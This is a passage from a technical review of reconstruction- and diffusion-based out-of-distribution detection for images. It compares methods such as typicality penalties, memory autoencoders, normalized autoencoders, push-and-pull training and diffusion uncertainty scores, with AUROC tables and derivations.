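and measures the reconstruction error after that shift. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4 and λ is 50. A point with length 56.4 moves by only 0.016, while one with length 63.9, which was typical of the more strongly altered images in one of their tests, moves by 1.16.

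Some of the test inputs were near in pixels because they were adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. On one set of these, made from CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner method, a plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.500, as expected if a smooth network can't distinguish an image from a barely altered copy. The flow's reconstruction error reached 0.961 without the penalty and 0.950 with it. The penalty can't help there, because the altered images have latent points of ordinary length. But for a flow trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, the penalty raised the AUROC for CelebA from 0.467 to 0.956.

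Osada and colleagues chose λ "empirically" and used 100 for the larger images, so tuning may have improved these figures. The score also depends on rounding, so the precision of the arithmetic could change it. The method does not fix autoencoders, whose reconstruction error comes mainly from the bottleneck. Osada and colleagues rejected VAEs for this method partly because VAEs reconstruct even familiar images poorly.

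### Disagreement between models

Several models trained separately on the same data might agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Choi and colleagues train a handful of models and compute

WAIC(x) = mean of log m(x) over the models − variance of log m(x) over the models

"WAIC, but Why?" scores an input by its mean log-likelihood across an ensemble of generative models minus the variance, so a low score marks the input as unfamiliar. The paper reports an AUROC of 1.000 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 with five Glow models, and 0.766 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST with five VAEs. Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate these results, and Havtorn and colleagues list 0.628 and 0.221 for ensembles of five PixelCNNs on the same two pairs.

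Shared features may explain this. If even Glow models trained on different datasets rank images similarly, models trained on the same dataset will probably give similar scores to an image of a house number. The mean can also outweigh the variance, as Yong and colleagues found with autoencoders.

Their Bayesian autoencoder is a set of networks whose weights are all plausible given the training data. They obtained these sets in several ways, including separate training runs and randomly switching off units, and used only the variance of the log-likelihood as the score. For MNIST against Fashion-MNIST with the Bernoulli loss, the AUROC was 0.230 for an ensemble's average log-likelihood, 0.314 for WAIC, and 0.999 for the variance. A single VAE reached 0.982 using the variance over sampled codes, which takes much less compute than training an ensemble.

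This is less impressive than it looks, because switching to squared error had already raised the plain autoencoder to 0.978. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, where squared error fails badly, Yong and colleagues could not get comparable results from any of their scores. They did not test near pairs, such as one digit against the others.

### Photographs of similar things

Two of the papers compared several scores for models trained on CIFAR-10, testing them on photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 more than house numbers do. Xiao and colleagues used a VAE. Osada and colleagues used Glow, with a plain autoencoder for comparison, and their LSUN column covers only bedrooms.

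| Score | Model | CelebA | LSUN | TinyImageNet | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | VAE | 0.714 | 0.691 | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Compressed length (PNG) | VAE | 0.641 | 0.624 | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Ratio to background model | VAE | 0.447 | 0.632 | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Error plus latent distance | VAE | 0.576 | 0.527 | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Reconstruction error | Autoencoder | 0.674 | 0.737 | 0.803 | Osada and colleagues |
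| Ratio to background model | Glow | 0.598 | 0.333 | 0.381 | Osada and colleagues |
| Compressed length | Glow | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.820 | Osada and colleagues |
| WAIC | Glow | 0.504 | 0.773 | 0.779 | Osada and colleagues |
| Length of latent point | Glow | 0.849 | 0.904 | 0.842 | Osada and colleagues |
| Error with typicality penalty | Glow | 0.936 | 0.974 | 0.957 | Osada and colleagues |

No score computed from a VAE exceeds 0.714 here, although likelihood regret reached 0.875 on SVHN. Correcting the reversed likelihoods on SVHN is easier than separating photographs whose likelihoods overlap.

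The people who designed that score reported the high figures in the last row, which may not reflect the photographs' content. In the same tests, the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.870 on LSUN's living rooms and 0.078 on its towers, and compressed length had 0.878 and 0.050. Such large differences between two kinds of scene from one collection suggest that something crude, perhaps large areas of sky, separates them from CIFAR-10. Shrinking larger pictures to 32 × 32 pixels could also contribute.

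CIFAR-100 would be a better test, since it needs no resizing, but among these papers only Nalisnick and colleagues report a result for it.

Recent work has not closed this gap using the trained model alone. The paired autoencoders in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still miss most 9s, and Kim and Yoon's flow detector (2026) relies on a separate pretrained network.

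## Can training stop an autoencoder from reconstructing the wrong inputs?

Ideally, an autoencoder's learned range would contain only the familiar groups, but ordinary training doesn't favor that range, because many larger ones give the same loss. Researchers have tried to narrow the range by limiting the codes that reach the decoder, by raising the error on inputs the network reconstructs too well, and by training on altered copies of familiar inputs. A fourth approach replaces reconstruction with a detector trained on synthetic anomalies.

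### Rebuilding from stored prototypes

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory is a list of N codes, m₁ to m_N, which the network learns during training. For each input, the network compares the encoder's code z with every stored code, and the decoder receives a weighted average of the stored codes in place of z:

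ẑ = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cos(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, mⱼ))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for codes pointing in opposite directions to 1 for codes pointing the same way. The weights are positive and add up to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained on 5s receives a 9 and outputs a 5 of similar shape, so the reconstruction error is large.

Suppose the earlier network for pairs of equal numbers had a memory holding the codes 1, 2 and 3. Any weighted average of them lies between 1 and 3, so the input (10, 10) comes back as (3, 3) at best, with a squared error of 98 instead of 0. The memory therefore prevents extrapolation, but it still allows blending, because an average can fall anywhere between the stored codes, including the gap between two familiar groups.

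Gong and colleagues recognise that a mixture of many stored codes might still rebuild an anomaly. Their formula makes such mixtures hard to avoid because it weights each code in proportion to the exponential of a cosine, which varies by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. With 100 stored codes, no code can have a weight above 0.07. Gong and colleagues therefore set every weight below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They also add a training penalty that favours using few codes.

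Using few codes makes it harder to reconstruct new in-distribution inputs. If the network for pairs could use only one stored code at a time, it would return (1.5, 1.5) as (1, 1) or (2, 2), with a squared error of 0.5. Yoon and colleagues likewise object that the memory limits how well the network generalises to in-distribution inputs.

The table gives the AUROC with and without the memory. The two video collections show pedestrians, and their anomalies include vehicles and fights.

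| Data | Plain autoencoder | Memory, all codes used | Memory, few codes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one digit normal | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, one class normal | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| UCSD-Ped2 video | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| ShanghaiTech video | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |

The gains from adding a memory are small. On UCSD-Ped2, a plain autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the numbers in its code also reached 0.929, so about half of the improvement doesn't require a memory. On CIFAR-10, the plain autoencoder in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* scored 0.690, well above the 0.609 with memory. The two papers used different architectures and protocols, and those differences evidently affect the scores more than the memory does.

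Yoon and colleagues couldn't test the memory on their missing-digit task because its training code wasn't public, so they tested a vector-quantised VAE, which also restricts the decoder to a finite list of codes. It averaged 0.736 over the ten digits, but scored only 0.272 when the missing digit was 1 and 0.596 when it was 9. Networks of this kind usually pick a code separately for each region of the image, so they can still reconstruct an unfamiliar image by combining codes for familiar parts. The memory that Gong and colleagues used for video could have the same problem, because it stores codes for small regions of a clip.

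### Compressing the latent space

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives two conditions under which reconstruction error is a valid score. The input's code must lie among the codes of familiar inputs, and the decoder must turn those codes back into familiar inputs. If both hold, the autoencoder always outputs something familiar, so an unfamiliar input's error is at least its distance from the nearest familiar input.

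If the first condition fails, the error could be anything. For example, an all-black image passes unchanged through a network without bias terms, whatever the training data were. Zhou therefore splits the probability that an input x is familiar into two factors:

P(x is familiar) = P(the code of x is familiar) × F(reconstruction error of x)

F is a decreasing function that turns an error into a probability. Estimating the first factor requires knowing where the familiar codes lie. Denouden and colleagues measured this after training, using distance from the average code. Zhou instead changes the training by adding a penalty that confines familiar codes to a small, known region. As the region shrinks, the network has to use a larger share of it to keep familiar inputs apart. Eventually, a code inside the region is very likely to come from a familiar input.

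But if the region is too small, familiar images lose detail and the second condition fails. Photographs are especially difficult because most of their detail is unrelated to whether they are familiar. Zhou's detector therefore rebuilds the features that a trained classifier computes in its second-to-last layer, rather than the image itself. It works one encoder layer at a time, so each decoder only has to restore what a single layer lost. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images let through only 0.2% of images cropped from TinyImageNet.

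That figure is little guide to performance on near-distribution inputs, since Zhou explicitly addresses inputs far from the training data. Even when both conditions are met, an unfamiliar input close to a familiar one can have a small error, as with the 9s that the capsule network redrew as 4s. The method also needs a trained classifier, which usually requires labels. Classifier features leave out detail that doesn't help tell the classes apart, so a detector built on them could miss damage such as a slight blur.

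### Raising the error where it is too low

Yoon and colleagues penalise good reconstruction outside the training data directly. Their normalized autoencoder treats the reconstruction error ℓ(x) as an energy, a quantity that is low where probability density is high:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω, where Ω = ∫ exp(−ℓ(x)/T) dx

T is a positive number called the temperature, which sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows. Dividing by Ω makes the density integrate to one. Training maximises the likelihood of the data, which means minimising

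(average of ℓ(x) over the training data) / T + log Ω

The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss. The second grows when the network reconstructs any input well, so it penalises networks that reconstruct a broad range of inputs. The linear network for pairs perfectly reconstructs every point on an infinite diagonal line, which makes its Ω infinite, so this training could never converge to it.

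Nobody can compute Ω for images, but training only needs its gradient. For the whole objective, the gradient with respect to the network's weights is

(1/T) × (average gradient of ℓ over training data − average gradient of ℓ over samples from p)

Each training step lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on inputs sampled from the model. Because the model assigns the highest probability to inputs with the lowest error, the samples tend to be those the network currently reconstructs best. If these include inputs unlike the training data, training raises their error. When the model's distribution matches that of the training data, the two effects cancel on average.

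A linear network shows how this training affects familiar inputs. Suppose its code is at least as wide as the input, and it multiplies an input by k along a direction in which the training data have variance v. A point at distance x from the mean along that direction has an error of (1 − k)²x², which makes p a Gaussian with variance T/(2(1 − k)²). Maximum likelihood sets this variance equal to v. With T = 1 and v = 50, one solution is k = 0.9, which shrinks familiar inputs by a tenth instead of copying them. The error becomes (T/2)(x²/v), so it grows with the square of the distance in standard deviations. A point ten standard deviations from the mean has a hundred times the error of a point one standard deviation away, whereas PCA would reconstruct both perfectly along any direction it keeps.

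The hard part is finding the samples. Starting from some input x₀, the method repeats

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (λ/T) ∇ℓ(xₜ) + σεₜ

where ∇ℓ is now the gradient with respect to the input, λ is a step size and εₜ is random noise of strength σ. Each step moves the input towards lower error, with some random wandering. A common shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts at training images and takes only a few steps, so it never reaches a blind spot far from the data. Yoon and colleagues start from a random code and first move it towards codes whose decoded images the network rebuilds well. They then decode the result and continue in pixel space. This resembles the search for blind spots that Bouman and Heskes later ran on finished networks, except that it happens at every training step.

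The table shows how much the starting point matters. It gives the AUROC on MNIST when one digit is missing from training:

| Missing digit | Plain autoencoder | Normalized, started at training images | Normalized, started from decoded codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.098 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.949 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.975 |
| 8 | 0.902 | 0.876 | 0.929 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.934 |
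| Average of all ten | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.955 |

The two normalized networks had the same objective, but the one whose samples stayed near the training images did no better than a plain autoencoder. The other did well even on 1s and 9s, which resemble the training digits in both low-level features and meaning. It also detected almost perfectly the collections of digit fragments (AUROC 0.999) and the recombined digits (0.992). For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.175 to 0.920 on SVHN and from 0.655 to 0.887 on CelebA.

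Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because Glow's density also integrates to one, yet Glow averaged only 0.505 on the missing digits. Yoon and colleagues suggest that simple images tend to lie in an autoencoder's learned range, so these images turn up among the samples and training raises their error.

The method is sensitive to its settings. In shortened runs with the digit 9 missing, the AUROC was 0.945 with 50 passes of ordinary training beforehand and 0.552 without any. It fell from 0.957 to 0.662 when the codes no longer had to lie on the surface of a sphere. Yoon and colleagues chose the settings using stand-in anomalies that differed from the test ones, such as plain grey images for the missing-digit task, and an engineer could do the same.

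Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, tested whether such a network learns the density of its training data. They trained one on points from two Gaussian clusters in a plane, using a code of three numbers, which is enough for a plain autoencoder to copy every input. The learned log-density had a correlation of 0.979 with the true one. The deviations grew with distance from the clusters, where a detector most needs accurate scores, although it only needs them to rank inputs correctly.

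### Training on altered inputs

Training a denoising autoencoder takes less computation. The network receives a disturbed training input s̃ = s + e and learns to return the original s. This discourages it from copying its input, but only close to the training data. In the missing-digit experiment, denoising raised the average AUROC from 0.677 to 0.731 but left the AUROC for the 1s at 0.124. It didn't improve SVHN detection.

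*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* adds a second term. If ŝ is the network's output for s̃ and d is a distance, the push-and-pull loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

The first term pulls the output towards the original input, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed input until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the disturbance. Setting α to zero removes the second term and leaves denoising. The full objective also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on undisturbed inputs and, optionally, a penalty that keeps the code sparse.

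Take an input s = (1, 1) and its disturbed version s̃ = (2, 0), which are 1.41 apart, and let α be 1. A network that copies the disturbed input has a pull term of 1.41 and a push term of 1.41, for a loss of 2.83. A network that returns (1, 1) has a loss of zero. With denoising alone, the copying network's loss would be only 1.41. If α is 2, the push term is still 1.41 when the network returns (1, 1). The network could reduce it by overshooting (1, 1), but the pull term would grow by at least as much, so the total loss would not fall.

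The method can also train a second autoencoder on the first one's codes with the same loss, as in the networks that caught many of the 1s by their code error. The controlled study used Bouman and Heskes' setup, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits:

| Network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bouman and Heskes' network, two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, denoising | 0.895 |
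| Nine-number code, push and pull | 0.897 |
| Same, with a second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| Same, with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| Same, with parts of the training inputs masked (full method) | 0.929 |

Widening the code accounts for 0.027 of the total 0.063 improvement. Push and pull alone adds 0.004, less than the standard deviation of 0.008 between runs of the nine-number network with different seeds. A second autoencoder adds nothing without push and pull. The two help only when combined, and sparsity then adds more.

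The best combination depends on the digits. With 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 as the normal digits, the full method reached 0.782, but leaving out the sparsity penalty raised that to 0.822. Both are well above the plain autoencoder's 0.704, but an engineer without anomalies to test on couldn't tell which version to use.

For the tests with a single normal class, the paper mostly used stronger alterations than noise. It cut patches out of the digits, rotated them and pasted them back. For photographs, it also shuffled patches or colour channels. The table separates the effects of the two terms:

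| Data | Plain autoencoder | Pull only | Push and pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Pulling alone produces about four fifths of the gain on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10, where most of the gain comes from pushing. Adding the second autoencoder raised the CIFAR-10 average to 71.7%, compared with 69.6% for the best competing method in the paper's comparison.

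As with the plain autoencoder, the researchers used anomalies to choose which version of each network to keep, and they also used them to choose α. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair, but someone without anomalies should expect less than 71.7%. On CIFAR-100, the full method averaged 0.689, while a method that learns to recognise geometric transformations of images reached 0.787. The researchers attribute both this gap and the missed 9s to the limits of pixel distance.

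### Training on synthetic anomalies

Mirzae and colleagues train a detector to reject images that are almost normal. They generate these images with the diffusion model from their benchmark, which learns to turn noise into images of the normal class but is stopped early in training. They then fine-tune a network pretrained on a large image collection to tell the generated images from real ones, and store its features for all the normal training images. The detector scores a new image by summing its squared distances to the nearest few stored features, without reconstructing anything.

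They expect early stopping to give near-distribution images because training a diffusion model minimises an upper bound on the average of −log m(x). Lowering this average also lowers the divergence KL(P ‖ m), so the model's distribution should approach the real one as training continues. In a generative adversarial network, another kind of image generator, quality rises and falls during training, so it is hard to know when to stop.

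But a small divergence doesn't guarantee that every generated image is near the data distribution. A model that produced perfect images half the time and arbitrary ones the other half would have a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is tiny compared with the roughly 7,000 nats it takes to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph with Glow. The steady rise in the measured quality and variety of the generated images during training is better evidence that they are near.

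The method improved AUROC over earlier detectors by roughly 8 percentage points on the benchmark's fine-grained collections, such as aircraft and blood cells, and by 12 points on flawed images from a generative adversarial network. A good result on the benchmark's early-stopped diffusion images is weaker evidence, because the detector trained on the same kind of image.

The approach assumes that future anomalies will differ from normal images in some of the same ways as an undertrained generator's mistakes do. That seems plausible for a slightly different animal or aircraft, but there is no particular reason to expect it of a tumour or a scratch on a lens. The generator may also produce some normal images, and training the detector to reject them would make it more likely to reject familiar ones. Mirzae and colleagues themselves warn that networks can learn to detect noise and artefacts in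 synthetic images instead of what makes a real anomaly abnormal.

### How far the narrowing reaches

Each of these methods acts only on the codes it restricts or the inputs it samples. The normalized autoencoder depends on which inputs its search reaches, and the push-and-pull loss depends on which alterations the designer chooses. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* proves that if the push term for a disturbed input is at most ε, the unsquared error on that input is at least α d(s̃, s) − ε, but the proof covers only disturbances that occur in training.

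The paper's experiment with damaged photographs tests whether the effect goes further. The networks trained on clean photographs and on copies with artificial blur, noise, resizing and compression, but never on rain or underwater images. The table gives the AUROC:

| Damage | Plain autoencoder | Push and pull | With second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightest motion blur | 0.727 | 0.608 | 0.600 |
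| Strongest motion blur | 0.572 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Rain, average of five collections | 0.440 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater, average of three groups | 0.295 | 0.967 | 0.985 |

The results for rain and underwater images suggest that the training carries over to new kinds of damage, but the clean images in those tests came from a separate collection of very high-resolution photographs, so the detector could have been responding partly to their finer detail. On GoPro, a collection of blurred video frames, push and pull had an AUROC of 0.947 when the clean images were sharp versions of the same frames, and 0.998 when they were the high-resolution photographs.

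The new training made detection worse in only one case in the table, the slightest blur, which changes the pixels least. If a network returns the same sharp frame for both a sharp input and its blurred version, the blurred version's error is higher only by about the amount of the blur. When the blur is slight, ordinary differences in error between scenes easily hide that increase.

The training also made the network worse at rebuilding clean photographs. On the clean versions of the motion-blur images, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 63.04 decibels for the plain autoencoder to 43.07 for the full method, about a hundredfold increase in squared error. This did little harm to detecting strong blur, which lowered the ratio by a further 11 decibels.

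It matters more when the clean images come from several sources. With push and pull, the sharp GoPro frames averaged 33.80 decibels, while the rainy pictures in the Rain100L collection averaged 38.60. The network rebuilt the rainy pictures better on average than the sharp video frames, possibly because the frames contain less fine detail than its training photographs. A threshold strict enough to flag most of those rainy pictures would also flag most of the sharp frames.

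## Do diffusion models avoid the failure?

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. They can also reconstruct an existing image after noise is added to it, and the reconstruction error is the difference between the result and the original. If this is measured as squared error, house numbers still score as more normal than photographs under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Scores based on the model's uncertainty work much better. They even separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fairly well, but only when the model was trained on CIFAR-10.

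### Noise as a bottleneck

The noisy version of an image x at noise level t is

xₜ = αₜx + βₜε

where ε is Gaussian noise. As the noise level rises, αₜ falls from 1 to 0 and βₜ rises from 0 to 1. Training shows a network D many noisy images and adjusts it to return the clean ones with the smallest possible squared error. The simplest reconstruction score is then

s(x) = average over ε of ‖x − D(xₜ, t)‖²

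Noise limits how much information about the image reaches D, as an autoencoder's narrow code does for its decoder. With almost no noise, nearly all the information remains, and D can return the image almost unchanged whether or not it resembles the training data. At the highest noise level, no information remains, so the output is unrelated to the image. At levels in between, D has to fill in what the noise destroyed, using what it learned from the training data. For a Gaussian pixel value, noise with a tenth of the value's standard deviation leaves about 3.3 bits of information about it. Noise with the same standard deviation as the value leaves half a bit, and noise with three times that standard deviation leaves less than a tenth of a bit.

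An autoencoder's designer has to choose one code width before training, but a diffusion model can be used at any noise level after a single training run. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) chose diffusion models for this reason in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, also treat noise levels as bottlenecks. For agents that learn from recorded behaviour, they flag an action as unfamiliar if its error after one denoising step exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recordings.

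### Many noise levels, or half an image

DDPM-OOD, a method by Graham and colleagues, adds noise to an image at 100 levels and reconstructs it from each. It compares every reconstruction with the original by squared error and by LPIPS, the distance between the features that the image classifier AlexNet computes for the two images. It then expresses each of the 200 measurements in standard deviations from the average for familiar images, and takes their mean as the score. Using 25 levels instead of 100 lowers the AUROC by less than 0.01 on average.

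The table compares this with a plain autoencoder, which uses squared error:

| Trained on | Tested against | Autoencoder | Diffusion, squared error | Diffusion, LPIPS | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.750 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
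| CelebA | CelebA upside down | 0.532 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |
| SVHN | SVHN mirrored | 0.499 | 0.608 | 0.560 | 0.616 |

Switching to a diffusion model helps even with squared error, but for CIFAR-10 against SVHN it raises the AUROC only to 0.402, which is still below chance. The rest of the improvement comes from LPIPS, so much of the success on SVHN depends on a classifier that learned its features from other images. LPIPS doesn't always help, either. When Javid and colleagues ran DDPM-OOD on a model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, its AUROC for SVHN was 0.208.

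Flipped images are near-distribution inputs that differ from the training data only in arrangement. The diffusion model detects upside-down faces, which all share one layout. It does little better than chance on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs and mirrored house numbers, although most mirrored digits are no longer valid digits. Graham and colleagues also tested six kinds of medical scan, and no score fell below 0.993, but it is easy to tell a hand X-ray from a head scan.

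LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect"), the method in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), hides part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. It covers half the image with an 8 × 8 checkerboard mask. The model then starts from noise and denoises step by step. At each step, LMD overwrites the visible squares with an equally noisy copy of the original, so the model generates only the hidden ones. LMD does this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and takes the median LPIPS distance as the score.

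On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, LMD had an AUROC of 0.992 with LPIPS and 0.155 with squared error. The error metric mattered less for digits and Japanese characters. A plain autoencoder trained on MNIST detected KMNIST with an AUROC of 0.999, but one trained on KMNIST had only 0.102 on MNIST, which quantifies the asymmetry that Feng and colleagues saw in their histograms. Inpainting raised the 0.102 to 0.835 with squared error and to 0.978 with LPIPS, so most of this improvement came from making the model fill in missing strokes.

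For CIFAR-100 images under a CIFAR-10 model, LMD reached 0.607. Measuring the distance with features from SimCLRv2, a stronger pretrained network, raised this to 0.713. But Liu and colleagues got 0.806 without any reconstruction, by scoring each image on the distance between its SimCLRv2 features and those of the training images.

### Why a perfect denoiser can prefer unfamiliar images

The failure with squared error doesn't come from poor training, because the split of the error gap into difficulty and mismatch, which Javid and colleagues proved, holds for ideal denoisers. Call them D_P for the familiar data P and D_Q for the unfamiliar data Q. Each returns the average of all the clean images from its own source that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable they are. A detector has only D_P, and at any noise level

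mean error on Q − mean error on P = (V_Q − V_P) + M

V_P is D_P's mean error on familiar images, and V_Q is the mean error D_Q would have on unfamiliar ones. Their difference is the difficulty term, which can be negative. The mismatch term, M, is the average of ‖D_Q(xₜ) − D_P(xₜ)‖² over noisy unfamiliar images, so it can't be negative.

To derive this, write the error on an unfamiliar image as

x − D_P(xₜ) = (x − D_Q(xₜ)) + (D_Q(xₜ) − D_P(xₜ))

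Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares and a cross term. For a given xₜ, the second bracket is fixed and the first averages to zero, because D_Q(xₜ) is the mean of x, so the cross term also averages to zero. The mean error on Q is then V_Q + M, and subtracting V_P gives the formula. The entropy decomposition for likelihood has the same form.

Javid and colleagues estimated the parts with trained denoisers, using one trained on SVHN in place of D_Q. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, M cancelled only 18% to 51% of the advantage that SVHN images get from being easier to denoise. The estimated parts summed to within 8.3% of the observed gap.

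M can be small for the same reason that one network fits similar datasets almost equally well. Javid and colleagues cite a finding by Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) that learned denoisers adapt to the geometry of the input image. For example, smoothing along an edge but not across it works for both a house number and the outline of a horse.

In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) had claimed the opposite, that unfamiliar data always have the larger error on average. Their proof compares two denoisers on the same data and shows that the wrong one does worse, which means that M is never negative. It doesn't follow that one denoiser does worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, because one dataset can be harder to denoise than the other. Shoushtari also co-wrote the later paper, which corrects the claim.

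### A point between two familiar groups

Javid and colleagues work out exactly a case where the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data lie on a third sheet halfway between them. Only the direction perpendicular to the sheets matters, so the problem reduces to one dimension.

Suppose familiar points are at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the unfamiliar point is at 0. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to a point gives a noisy value y, for which the ideal denoiser is

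D(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

Under heavy noise, y carries little information about which familiar point it came from, so D returns roughly the average of the two, 0. The unfamiliar point then has an error near 0, while both familiar points have an error near 1. This is the same weakness that let autoencoders rebuild points in the gap between two clusters, and here it affects an optimal denoiser.

But the denoiser returns 0 because it can't tell −1 from +1, and this uncertainty is itself measurable. Given y, the clean value is −1 or +1, with mean D(y) and variance

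1 − D(y)²

The table gives the averages over the noise:

| σ | Error, unfamiliar point | Error, familiar points | Uncertainty, unfamiliar point | Uncertainty, familiar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A denoiser trained only on the unfamiliar point would always return 0 and make no error, so V_Q is 0. At σ = 3, V_P is 0.90 and M is 0.09, so the decomposition gives a gap of −0.81.

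The error ranks the points correctly at σ = 0.5 and wrongly at the two higher noise levels. The uncertainty is higher for the unfamiliar point at every noise level, because noisy copies of a point at 0 land near the middle more often than noisy copies of −1 or +1. But the difference almost disappears at σ = 3, so uncertainty is most useful at low and moderate noise.

With many dimensions and many groups, the uncertainty is a covariance matrix with two parts: the uncertainty that would remain if the group were known, and the disagreement between the predictions for each group. Averaging the predictions removes the disagreement from the output but leaves it in the covariance. Javid and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalues of this matrix (the variances along its most uncertain directions) are higher on average for the middle sheet at every noise level except the extremes. The proof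 requires the sheets to be far enough apart that the disagreement is among those largest eigenvalues.

The proof covers only unfamiliar data that lie between familiar groups. A point at 5 lies outside them. At σ = 1, the denoiser assigns nearly all the probability to +1 as the point's origin, so the uncertainty is only about 0.001, far below that of the familiar points, while the error is about 16. The error therefore detects a point that the uncertainty misses, which is a good reason to use both.

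### Measuring the uncertainty

One trained denoiser is enough to measure the uncertainty, because the variance of the clean value given y equals σ² times the slope of D at y. In the example with σ = 1, moving y from −0.1 to 0.1 moves the output by almost 0.2, so the slope and the variance are both close to 1. Moving y from 1.9 to 2.1 moves the output by only 0.014, so both are about 0.07.

Shoushtari and colleagues apply this to images in a score called EigenScore. They nudge the noisy image forwards and backwards along a direction and record how the denoised image changes. That change becomes the next direction, and after a few repetitions the directions settle on those of greatest uncertainty in the denoised image. To compute the score, they add up the largest few eigenvalues, average them over repeated draws of noise, standardise the result using the training images and sum it over several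 noise levels.

They argue that heavy noise pushes every eigenvalue towards the variance of the noise, so they use only the largest ones. The two-point example contradicts this, since the noise variance at σ = 3 is 9 and the uncertainty never exceeds 1. Javid and colleagues show that the uncertainty approaches the variance of the familiar data instead. Either way, the eigenvalues stop depending on the image, so the advice to avoid heavy noise still holds. The largest eigenvalue alone did slightly better than the top three, averaging 0.840 against 0.834.

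The DUO method of Javid and colleagues combines the error after a single denoising step with a different measure of sensitivity. It slightly shifts the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures the response of a layer inside the network, because later layers may weaken the signal before it reaches the output. When SVHN was the unfamiliar data, sensitivity inside the network was higher for SVHN images than for familiar ones, but sensitivity at the output was about the same or lower.

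DUO needs no unfamiliar data. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates familiar images from rotated and upside-down copies of them, and the three noise levels at which the sensitivity varies least among familiar images. The final score is

γ × (standardised error) + (1 − γ) × (standardised sensitivity)

The rotated and flipped copies also determine γ, which is 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA.

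Bomatter and colleagues run their flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, backwards to turn an image into noise. For a familiar image, the noise values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The researchers test whether the values have the right distribution and whether they form patterns, and flag the image if either result is unusual. This method beat likelihood and the typicality test, but the main comparison pairs CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, which depict very different subjects.

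### Results on twelve pairs

Javid and colleagues trained models on CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested each against the other three datasets. The table shows some of the twelve pairs, with the training dataset first, as well as the average over all twelve and the time per image on one A100 GPU.

| Score | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Average of 12 | Seconds |
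|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error alone | 0.601 | 0.524 | 0.148 | 0.697 | 0.704 | – |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.821 | 0.595 | 0.771 | 190.85 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.944 | 0.496 | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.897 | 0.28 |

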